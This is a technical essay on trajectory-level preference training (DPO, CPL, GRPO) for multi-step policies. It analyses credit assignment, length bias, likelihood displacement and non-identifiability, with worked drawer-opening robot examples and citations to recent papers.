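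Judging decisions also takes knowledge that a rater may not have. A rater who watches one successful yank cannot tell that yanking breaks one handle in ten. The regret model assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of raters with less expertise.

Automated labels are less ambiguous. A program that checks whether the drawer is open, or whether an agent bought the right product, scores the outcome, including any luck. If the environment is random, such labels do not follow regret, so CPL's guarantee does not apply to them. In the drawer example, DPO starts to favour the yank once about 63% of the labels follow outcomes and the rest follow regret.

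Xiong and colleagues describe a technique from work on mathematical reasoning that makes an automated score depend less on luck. It runs many continuations from the same step and scores the step by the fraction that reach the right answer. This fraction estimates the average result of an action, so comparing such scores comes closer to comparing decisions. The technique requires returning to the same state repeatedly, which is easy with text or a simulator but rarely possible with a robot or a car on a public road.

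## What does a single label on a whole trajectory teach each step?

The label on a pair of trajectories records which one won, but not which steps decided the outcome. Under the DPO loss, every action in the winner gets the same push toward higher probability, and every action in the loser gets the same push toward lower probability. Many of these pushes go the wrong way, such as when a winning trajectory contains a bad action, and this is the usual argument against trajectory-level training. But most of the wrong pushes cancel in a large enough dataset, so the harm depends on the number of pairs, the length of the trajectories and where the trajectories came from.

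### One weight for every step

For a single pair, let $M_\theta=\ell_\theta(\tau^w)-\ell_\theta(\tau^l)$ be the margin. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)$, and its gradient, which determines how each training step changes the network, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\Big].$$

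The reference policy is frozen, so it has no gradient and affects the update only through $M_\theta$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$ is the pair's weight. It starts at one half, approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, and approaches 0 as the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the weight is the same for every token of an answer, and in the trajectory-level loss it is also the same for every step.

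In the drawer example, with $\beta=0.1$, the first update raises the log-probability of attempt A's missed grasp at step 15 with a coefficient of 0.05 and lowers that of attempt B's clean grasp with the same coefficient. B's slip at step 41 decided the comparison, but it gets the same coefficient as each of the 40 steps before it.

Shi and colleagues derive a variant that gives each step a different coefficient. Step $t$, counting from zero, gets $\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$ times the pair's weight, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten steps, the sixth action gets 37% of the first action's weight, and the last gets 6%. The coefficient depends only on a step's position, so the variant weights early actions more heavily whether they were good or bad.

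Researchers working on language-model agents often treat uniform credit as simply a mistake. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) object that useful actions in a failed attempt receive the same penalty as the error that caused the failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that most failed attempts are mostly correct, and cites work on a method called TGPO for the claim that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. Lower final performance doesn't necessarily mean that training was unstable. The objection to uniform credit also describes the effect of a single pair, whereas training adds up the effects of all pairs.

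### Where the wrong pushes cancel

If a winner and a loser take the same action in the same state, their terms in the gradient are identical and cancel exactly. Other wrong updates cancel only on average, over many pairs. Suppose every 50-step attempt at the drawer involves the same 50 two-way choices, and the reference policy makes each one at random with equal odds. Only one choice affects which attempt wins. When the attempts in a pair differ on it, the one with the better option wins 70% of the time. The other 49 choices are routine, such as whether to tilt the wrist left or right on the way to the handle.

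The first update's push towards an option is proportional to the number of pairs in which only the winner took it minus the number in which only the loser did, because all pairs have equal weight at the start.

| Push | 100 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the better option at the choice that matters (average) | 20 | 2,000 |
| At one routine choice, in a random direction (typical size) | 7 | 71 |
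| At 49 routine choices combined | 50 | 500 |
| At 199 routine choices combined, for a 200-step task | 100 | 1,000 |

Training pushes the better option down whenever it appears in a losing trajectory, but the option appears more often in winning ones, so the net push is upward. At the routine choices there is nothing to learn and the average push is zero, which leaves only noise. With 100 pairs, this noise is two and a half times as large as the useful push, and with 10,000 pairs it is a quarter as large. A 200-step task needs about four times as many pairs to reach the same ratio of noise to useful push.

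A network uses the same weights at every step, so random updates from routine choices also disturb the choice that matters. These updates would be harmless if they affected only the routine choices, where both options work equally well.

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) proves this kind of cancellation for online reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the current policy attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its return minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The same advantage multiplies every action in the attempt, much as DPO's weight does. If all the attempts have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and the outcomes provide no gradient (*ProCAP*, 2026).

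Pernot and Retault define a state as routine if the distribution of the final return is the same whichever action the policy takes there. The advantage then has the same average, $c$, for every action, and the expected push in that state is

$$c\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The variance does not cancel, and under their assumptions it grows in proportion to the number of routine steps. A method with a perfect estimate of each action's value would assign zero credit to every routine action and avoid this noise. Its signal-to-noise ratio would exceed that of the trajectory-level method by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of steps that affect the return. So a long task made up of real decisions may suit a trajectory-level method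 well enough, while an equally long one with few decisions does not.

They tested the prediction in an artificial maze of doors, where they could add routine steps without changing the real decisions. With one real decision in every 51 steps, the step-level method's signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training was 17 times higher than the trajectory-level method's, but the trajectory-level method needed only about 2.1 times as many training steps to reach the same success rate. When every step was a real decision, the two methods needed about the same number of training steps. These counts leave out the extra simulations that the step-level method ran to estimate the value of each state. In this experiment the noise slowed learning but did not prevent it, though the maze was tiny and the policy was trained on fresh attempts throughout.

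Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, argue that noise is only part of the problem. They used GRPO to train language models to write long reports, and found that scoring each paragraph separately worked better than giving the whole document one score. To test whether noise explained the difference, they summed the paragraph scores and increased the number of samples per group to the number of segments in a document. This still did worse than scoring paragraphs separately. They attribute the gap to interference, meaning that the training update for each paragraph also depends on the scores of all the others.

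On average, however, the scores of earlier paragraphs don't affect that push, because nothing written later can change them. The scores of later paragraphs should affect it if an early paragraph influences how the rest turns out. Scoring each paragraph separately also gave training more detailed information. So the experiment shows that step-level grades are useful when a good grader exists, but it is weaker evidence that uniform credit pushes training in the wrong direction.

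### Why fixed recordings weaken the cancellation

An online method draws fresh attempts as it learns, so its random errors vary between updates and partly average out. Standard DPO trains on one fixed set of pairs. If left tilts happen to be more common among the winners in 100 recorded pairs, every pass over the data pushes the policy towards tilting left. Rerunning the experiment with another seed will not reveal the problem, because every seed uses the same pairs.

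The cancellation also requires winners and losers to come from the same policy. Gao and colleagues pair expert trajectories with worse ones from the reference policy. Suppose the expert always tilts the wrist left and the reference policy does so half the time. Then in half the pairs only the winner tilts left, and there are no pairs in which only the loser does, so the push towards tilting left is systematic and grows with the dataset. The policy copies the expert's habits along with the expert's skill. This may well help if the expert is good, but the label does not show which differences mattered.

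There is a further difficulty in states that only losing trajectories reach, such as those after B's gripper slips. Suppose the arm has two equally good ways to pull back, $a$ and $b$, and the recordings contain each half the time. Training noise has moved the policy to 55% $a$ and 45% $b$. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a)$ with respect to the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ is 0.45, and that of $\log\pi_\theta(b)$ is −0.55. DPO pushes against both actions equally often, so the average push on the log-odds is proportional to

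$$-(0.5\times0.45-0.5\times0.55)=+0.05 .$$

The policy therefore moves further towards $a$, and the push grows as it moves. The weight of each pair shifts slightly in the opposite direction, but with $\beta=0.1$ that offsets only about a twentieth of the effect. In a state that only winners reach, the sign reverses and the policy returns towards 50%. With fresh samples, $a$ would make up 55% of the data, and the sum would be exactly zero.

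A real robot arm also never returns to exactly the same joint angles. If training raises an action's probability in one recording and lowers it in another, the two changes cancel only if the network responds to both states in nearly the same way. A large network trained for many passes on a few hundred pairs can learn the details of each recording separately.

### Large updates first, then almost none

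The pair's weight depends on the total margin, summed over steps. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the policy has come to favour each of the winner's actions over the loser's matching action by 0.2 nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability, so 0.2 nats multiplies the odds by 1.22). The weight then depends heavily on trajectory length.

| Steps in each trajectory | Total margin | Weight of the pair | Gap per step at which the weight falls to 0.018 |
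|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 40 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.2 |

At the start of training, by contrast, the weight is 0.5 at every length, and the gradient sums 20 terms for the ten-step pair and 400 for the 200-step pair. The longer pair's gradient is about 4.5 times as large if the terms point in unrelated directions, and 20 times as large if they all point the same way. Long trajectories therefore produce big updates early on and almost none once the policy's probabilities at each step have changed a little.

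Most networks are trained with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. This weakens both effects when all the pairs have the same length, but it does not remove the imbalance in a dataset of mixed lengths. If the gap per step is the same, each step of the ten-step pair has 25 times the weight of a step in the 200-step pair.

If the winner's return really is 4 points higher and DPO's assumptions hold, a margin of 40 is the correct total at $\beta=0.1$, so the early fade is not an error in itself. But the total can be right while its distribution over the steps is wrong. Suppose one of 200 choices decided the result, its two options were equally likely at first, and training spread the margin evenly over all 200. The policy now makes the better choice only 55% of the time, although the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.018, leaving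 hardly any gradient to improve it. Data in which many pairs pass through the same choice would prevent this, because updates to the irrelevant choices would cancel while updates to the decisive one would accumulate. With few pairs, the network can reach a low loss through hundreds of small, irrelevant adjustments.

*Self-Explore* (2024) reports this kind of saturation on multi-step mathematics. The share of pairs in which the policy rated the preferred solution higher quickly rose to nearly 100% on both datasets, compared with 60–70% in the original DPO work. The paper suggests that this happened because the number of questions was limited and different models wrote the preferred and rejected solutions, and it warns of overfitting. It did not vary solution length, so causes other than the summed margin could account for the result.

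### Pairs of unequal length

Failures often last longer than successes because a stuck agent keeps trying until it runs out of turns. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an agent that completed a simulated household task in 14 turns on one attempt and failed after 50 on another. In trajectory-level DPO, such a pair would contribute 14 terms that push action probabilities up and 50 that push them down. If the log-probability of every recorded action fell by 0.1 nats, the margin would rise by $5.0-1.4=3.6$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.53, although the policy had learned nothing about which actions were better.

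When the preferred trajectory is the longer one, the same arithmetic favours raising the log-ratio at every step of both trajectories. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that, in language models, a much longer preferred answer gets an overestimated reward and contributes more to the gradient, which encourages verbosity. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise finds that DPO is more sensitive to pairs that differ greatly in length. *Limite 1B* (2026) averages the log-ratio over tokens for this reason when training a small language model.

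Shi and colleagues normalise for length for a related reason, because without discounting, a 14-step winner and a 50-step loser would leave 36 copies of their normalising constant uncancelled. The imbalance also occurs in online reinforcement learning, the subject of *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, where some training code stores each turn as a separate example. The 50-turn failure then counts 3.6 times as much as the 14-turn success in any average over examples.

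### How segment length affects Decision Transformers

Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, varied how many steps share one score. They trained Decision Transformers on recordings, then let them act in a simulator and updated them on the results using GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. They had to remove return relabelling, a standard step in earlier online training, because it made the updates unstable. Fine-tuning used no preference pairs or fixed dataset, so the results apply to offline DPO only by analogy.

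In Ant-medium, a simulated four-legged robot must learn to walk from recordings of middling quality. The policy did not learn when trained on full trajectories, with every action credited with the attempt's entire return. Luo and Zhu then switched to segments. They picked several states from each full attempt, favouring those where the policy was least certain, and reset the simulator to each one. From each state, the policy made a group of short attempts. Each then continued for another 30 to 400 steps, depending on the task, using the policy's average action to reduce noise. Rewards from both the short attempt and its continuation determined the attempt's score, but only the actions in the short attempt were trained. This method raised the normalised score on Ant-medium from 86.2 before fine-tuning to 147.5 at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

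Besides changing the length, the switch made all the segments in a group begin in the same state, which Luo and Zhu report was essential for convergence. When they mixed starting states within a group, learning became much less stable. This fits the previous section's account of comparisons between different starting states.

A cleaner test varies only the segment length. Longer segments destabilised training and lowered the score, and very short ones also did worse than those in between. Luo and Zhu suggest that very short segments from similar states are too alike to provide a useful signal. GRPO may make this worse, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences, including random ones. A variant that scored single actions with a separately learned value function still performed well, so short segments seem workable if their scores are informative. Training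 also became unstable or collapsed when the continuation added too few steps.

The trouble with longer segments could come from credit assignment or from the importance ratio, and the ablation cannot separate the two. The importance ratio is the probability of the sampled actions under the current policy divided by their probability under the policy that sampled them. Luo and Zhu compute it for the whole segment, so it is a product over steps. If each action's log-probability has risen by 0.02 nats, the ratio is 1.22 after 10 steps and 55 after 200. GRPO limits the effect of large ratios on segments that scored above average, but for segments that scored below average, a large ratio multiplies the update. DPO has no importance ratio, so any instability from this source would not affect it.

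### Whether one label per trajectory contains enough information

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language-model agents and related topics, and concludes that signals based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks get longer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) limits this conclusion by proving that learning from a trajectory's total reward is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the horizon, provided the data cover the right states and actions.

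They consider $n$ recorded trajectories, each with its total reward and no step rewards. A learner picks the step-reward function, from a finite set $\mathcal R$ that contains the true one, whose sums best fit the totals. For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the fitted rewards. If every trajectory's return lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

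$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C(\pi)=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{data}}_t(s,a)} .$$

Here $d^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $d^{\mathrm{data}}_t$ is the same probability for the policy that made the recordings. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The coverage number $C(\pi)$ is large if $\pi$ often does something that the recordings rarely contain.

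Sums can reveal something about the individual rewards, even though an error of +5 at one step could hide an error of −5 at another. The proof relies on the Markov property, under which what happens next depends on the current state and not on how the policy got there. Trajectories enter and leave a common state by different routes, in every combination. If the fitted rewards were too high on some routes in and too low on others, some of the totals would be wrong. The errors can therefore differ only slightly between routes through any state that the recordings visit often.

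Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences, including DPO. The DPO version assumes deterministic transitions and a set of candidate policies that includes the best one for the penalised objective. It also assumes that no candidate's log-ratio exceeds $V_{\max}/\beta$ in absolute value on any trajectory, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The bound again contains a factor of $T^{3/2}$, now multiplied by $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$. The exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a comparison gives little information when one trajectory is much better than the other. Raising $V_{\max}$ from 1 to 3 makes the bound about 160 times larger.

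The result is most valuable because it measures coverage by the probability ratio for each state and action, whereas earlier analyses depended on the ratio for whole trajectories. Suppose the best policy always takes an action that the recordings contain half the time. Over 50 steps, the ratio for the whole trajectory is $2^{50}$, about a million billion. If these choices do not affect which states come next, the ratio for each state and action is only 2. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage largely disappears for language models generating text, because the state includes everything written so far and different histories therefore never lead to the same state. An agent that conditions on its full transcript has the same problem. A Decision Transformer's inputs include up to $K$ recent steps, so if they count as the state, its state-action ratio also moves toward the ratio for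 whole trajectories.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a looser version of the same idea. When the final outcome depends closely on whether each step is correct, a model that learns to predict the outcome must also encode information about the steps. The argument weakens if the steps determine the outcome only loosely, as when an object can slip after a clean grasp.

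Online learning has a harder worst case. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes in a number of attempts proportional to $T^3$, again under conditions on coverage and on the functions available to the learner. But outcome labels can be inadequate even when the horizon is short. The paper also constructs a problem with only two steps and known transitions in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward features when learning from outcomes, but only about quadratically when learning from step rewards.

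None of these guarantees rules out unstable training. Going from 10 steps to 200 makes the $T^{3/2}$ factor 89 times larger, so guaranteeing the same accuracy under the theorem requires 8,000 times as many trajectories. Even with good coverage, $C=2$, and returns no higher than 1, the DPO bound at 50 steps is uninformative below roughly 14 million pairs, ignoring the omitted constant and the number of candidate policies. This is a worst-case bound, so real problems may need far fewer pairs, but it provides no useful guarantee for a dataset of a few thousand.

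The theorem also covers only the policy that exactly minimises the loss, not the policies that gradient descent passes through on the way. Those can have a low loss and still act badly, like the policy above that made the better choice 55% of the time. Jia and colleagues suspect that any gap in practice between outcome and step-level supervision comes from the algorithms. Unlike the shared weight in trajectory-level DPO, their main procedure assigns credit explicitly, using the totals to estimate a reward for every step before training a policy.

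Training also doesn't enforce the theorem's limit on log-ratios. With returns between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 10 nats for an entire trajectory, so the margin of a pair can be at most 20. The 200-step pair in the calculation above reached 40 with a gap of only 0.2 nats per step. Once the policy ranks every recorded pair correctly, the loss can keep falling as the margins grow, even past 20.

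## Why can training make the preferred actions less likely?

The DPO loss can improve while both trajectories become less likely, because it depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Since probabilities add up to one, any probability the two trajectories lose must go to behaviour that no rater compared. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) illustrates this with three possible responses, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the reference policy. The only training pair ranks B above A. Training could raise the difference between their log-ratios to 1 by moving probability from A to B, leaving A, B and C at about 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30. Probabilities of about 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 would give the same loss, but the preferred response, B, would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, while C, which is not in the training pair, would more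 than double.

### How one update can lower both probabilities

Every update contains a term that raises the winner's probability, so it is not obvious why the winner would ever fall. The reason is that the same network weights determine both probabilities. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. A small training step moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

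$$\Delta\log\pi(w)\propto\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2 .$$

The winner's change minus the loser's is $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows. But the winner's own probability falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be longer. Lowering the loser's probability then lowers the winner's by more than the direct update raises it.

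For a single choice between actions, training cannot make the preferred action less likely if each action has its own independently adjustable score, because the first expression then equals $1-\pi(w)+\pi(l)$, which is positive. Neural networks compute all their scores from shared features, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

### Displacement in language models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave likelihood displacement its name and produced it in about the smallest experiment possible. Other researchers had already seen preferred answers become less likely, and had blamed limited model capacity, the number of examples or tokens, or the supervised training that came before. Razin and colleagues trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred token and one rejected token. The prompt asked whether the model agreed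 with a statement. The preferred token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 of probability. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Fall in the preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
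| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yeah |

The largest fall in a preferred token's probability was harmless, because the probability moved to variants such as a lower-case "yes". The harmful shifts came from pairs in which the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings.

A language model summarises the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction, which can make the preferred token less likely.

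In a toy example, let the first coordinate of each vector stand for agreement and the second for emphasis, with Yes at $(1,0)$, No at $(-1,0)$ and Never at $(-2,1)$. No minus Never is $(1,-1)$, which points towards Yes because Never is a stronger form of No. Moving the hidden embedding by twice this difference raises the score of Yes by 2, lowers that of No by 2 and lowers that of Never by 6. If the probabilities were 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Never and 0.05 for Yes, No falls to 0.24 and Yes rises to 0.76. The margin of No over Never has grown by 4, but Yes is now the most likely answer.

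For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that has the same form as the condition on gradients above:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\;\sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k h^w_k\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

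Displacement can also undo the purpose of the training. Another experiment used DPO to teach two models to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote a pair of answers to every prompt, and the labels ranked refusals above other answers. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves models in general use, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless.

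In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated $g_w\cdot g_l$ for test pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and found it positive for 71.4% of them. In those pairs, pushing the rejected response down also pulls the preferred one down. The preferred response actually falls only if this pull outweighs the direct push upward, so 71.4% is not the share that fall. Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor below one, which weakens the pull but also leaves a smaller margin between the two responses.

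Im and colleagues measured how DPO training changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10 nats, making it about 22,000 times less likely. A few outlier tokens therefore account for much of the fall in likelihood. Im and colleagues think this explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses less likely.

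For a policy that acts over many steps, how the drop in log-probability is spread across those steps matters at least as much as its total size. A drop of 10 nats over 50 steps could mean that each action became 18% less likely, or that one action practically disappeared. If that action was the grasp, the robot can no longer open the drawer. The log-probability of the whole trajectory is the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to look at individual steps to tell them apart.

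### Trajectories that share most of their steps

Similar pairs are common in sequential tasks. Two attempts at the drawer might go through the same states and actions for 45 steps and differ in only five. The terms for the 45 shared steps cancel in the gradient, so the loss has no direct effect on them, but training on the other five steps can still change their probabilities. If it lowers the log-probability of each shared action by 0.1 nats, this makes the winning trajectory 90 times less likely without changing the margin.

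Shared actions also tend to lose probability. A policy trained to imitate recordings already gives most routine actions a high probability, so a random disturbance can lower it a lot but raise it only a little. If an action has a probability of 95% and there is one alternative, raising its log-odds by 1 adds 0.03 nats to its log-probability, while lowering them by 1 subtracts 0.08. If disturbances in both directions are equally common, the average loss is 0.025 nats per step. Over 45 steps that adds up to 1.1 nats, which makes the sequence about a third as likely.

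Unequal trajectory lengths may add to the problem. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with a high CHES score often had a longer rejected response, because a model's hidden embeddings nearly always have positive dot products. If every such product were 1, a 14-step preferred trajectory paired with a 50-step rejected one would score $14\times50-14^2=504$, and swapping the two would give −1,800. Agents that get stuck tend to produce pairs in which the rejected trajectory is longer. The original finding was about tokens, so extending it to steps is only a prediction.

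Razin, Yang and Im and their colleagues all experimented on language models that answer a single prompt, so their results do not show how large displacement is in control policies. Hejna and colleagues provide closer evidence. They used CPL to train simulated robot arms on a fixed dataset of 64-step segments, with preference labels computed from an expert policy's value function. But their main results are success rates averaged over the best eight consecutive checkpoints. Success rates cannot show whether the preferred actions became less likely, and choosing the best checkpoints would hide a late collapse.

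### Overshooting with continuous actions

Continuous actions can produce displacement without any interference between steps. Suppose the policy is a Gaussian with variance 1, as when one reads a squared-error Decision Transformer as a probability model. Its mean $\mu$ starts at 0, which is also the reference policy's mean. The action is how many centimetres to move the gripper towards the handle, and the one training pair prefers moving 1 cm to staying put. The log-ratios of the two actions are

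$$\ell(1)=\mu-\tfrac12\mu^2,\qquad \ell(0)=-\tfrac12\mu^2,$$

and the margin is simply $\mu$. The loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\mu)$, falls as $\mu$ increases, however large $\mu$ already is.

| Mean of the policy | Log-ratio of the preferred action | Log-ratio of the rejected action | Margin | Loss at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.60 |
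| 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | −7.5 | −12.5 | 5 | 0.47 |

The preferred action is most likely when the mean is 1 cm. At 2 cm it is only as likely as it was at the start, and at 3 cm it is less than a quarter as likely as it was at the start, even though the loss has improved throughout. The preferred action pulls the mean toward itself with a force of $1-\mu$, and the rejected action pushes it away with a force of $\mu$. These forces always add up to 1, so the mean keeps increasing. Beyond 1 cm, the preferred action pulls the mean back, but the push from the rejected action also grows and is always stronger. On a real robot, the mean would presumably stop at the largest movement the controller allows.

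Noisy labels would stop the drift, but perhaps very late. If 73% of raters prefer 1 cm, the loss is lowest when $\beta\mu=1$, which at $\beta=0.1$ puts the mean at 10 cm, a distance the raters were not asked about. Multiplying the reference Gaussian by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ gives another Gaussian with the same variance only if the reward $r$ is linear in the action, so this policy can only represent rewards that steadily rise or steadily fall with distance.

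Adding a pair that prefers 1 cm to 2 cm does not help. Its margin is $-\mu$, so the two margins cancel and the loss is lowest at a mean of 0 cm, even though 1 cm was preferred in both comparisons. Ordinary regression on the preferred action would put the mean at 1 cm. If training can also adjust the variance, the mean does approach 1 cm, but only as the variance shrinks towards zero, and again there is no point at which training would stop.

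### Why negative examples have no natural stopping point

The runaway mean is a case of a more general problem with learning from failures in old data. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse it for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which multiplies the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability by its reward. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and recordings from a fixed policy $\mu_{\mathrm{data}}$, the average update maximises

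$$\sum_{\tau\in\text{successes}}\mu_{\mathrm{data}}(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\;-\sum_{\tau\in\text{failures}}\mu_{\mathrm{data}}(\tau)\log\pi(\tau).$$

The first sum rewards imitating the successes. It cannot exceed zero, and it is highest when the policy reproduces them in their recorded proportions. The second grows without limit as the probability of even one failed trajectory approaches zero. Cutting a failure's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective exactly as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, though it changes the robot's behavior far less. The accompanying changes to the network's weights can damage everything else it does.

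The problem does not arise when the policy generates its own training data, because once a failure becomes rare, the policy almost never samples it and training stops lowering its probability. A fixed dataset contains the same failure on every pass, so training keeps lowering its probability even after the policy has almost stopped producing it.

DPO softens this effect because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, but the loss reaches zero only at an infinite margin. If the policy can rank every recorded pair correctly, no finite setting of its probabilities minimises the loss. Contradictory labels on the same pair would create a finite minimum, but long trajectories hardly ever recur, so each pair usually has a single label. In the Gaussian example with $\beta=0.1$, the mean eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each tenfold increase in updates adds about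 23 cm.

Le Roux and colleagues compared the methods by training Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems as the model moved further from the policy that had generated the data. Plain REINFORCE's accuracy dropped substantially. DPO kept its accuracy better, so the shrinking weight seems to help in practice.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Even a perfect optimiser could not choose between good and bad policies if they fit the labels equally well. Hejna and colleagues show this for CPL by rewriting it as logistic regression. Let $\log\pi$ be a long vector with one entry for every possible state-action pair. For comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be a vector of the same length, with $\gamma^t$ where the preferred segment took that action at step $t$, $-\gamma^t$ where the rejected segment did, and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

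$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,x_i^{\top}\log\pi\big).$$

Let the vectors $x_i$ be the rows of a matrix $X$. Any change $u$ to $\log\pi$ in the null space of $X$, meaning $Xu=0$, leaves every margin unchanged, and therefore the loss. A reference policy only adds a constant to each margin, so the argument also applies to trajectory-level DPO.

The null space is very large for long trajectories. A thousand pairs of 50-step attempts contain 100,000 recorded actions. If none of them repeats, the thousand labels restrict at most 1,000 of the 100,000 independent directions and leave at least 99,000 free, in addition to those for unrecorded actions. The policy's probabilities must still add up to one in every state, but the probabilities of unrecorded actions can change to make up the difference.

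Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which only the first two actions are compared and each is preferred half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, and so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. They prove that every policy CPL can learn is optimal for some reward function. The second policy would be right if the third action were better than the other two, and we cannot rule that out from the labels.

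This argument identifies policies with the same loss, but it does not predict which of them training will reach. Training starts at the reference policy, so it may well end near a sensible solution, especially if training is short. However, the reference policy gives less protection than its role in the derivation suggests. In RLHF's second stage, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy applies to the actions that the current policy samples, including new ones. The DPO loss contains log-ratios only for recorded actions. If these all fall by the same amount, the policy can move 80% of the probability to an unrecorded action without increasing the loss. The SFT anchor and a CPL term that gives rejected segments less weight, both discussed later, favour policies that keep the recorded actions likely.

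### When winners and losers visit different states

When two actions are taken from the same state, a label shows which one to favour. But two trajectories soon separate, after which no state contains both a preferred and a rejected action. In states that only the rejected trajectory visited, the update lowers the probability of the action taken there without indicating what to do instead. Suppose that after a slip the policy would pull again with probability 0.6, reopen the gripper with probability 0.3 and push the drawer with probability 0.1. If the rejected attempt pulled again, training makes pulling less likely and the other two actions more likely, but nothing in the pair shows that reopening the gripper is sensible and pushing is not.

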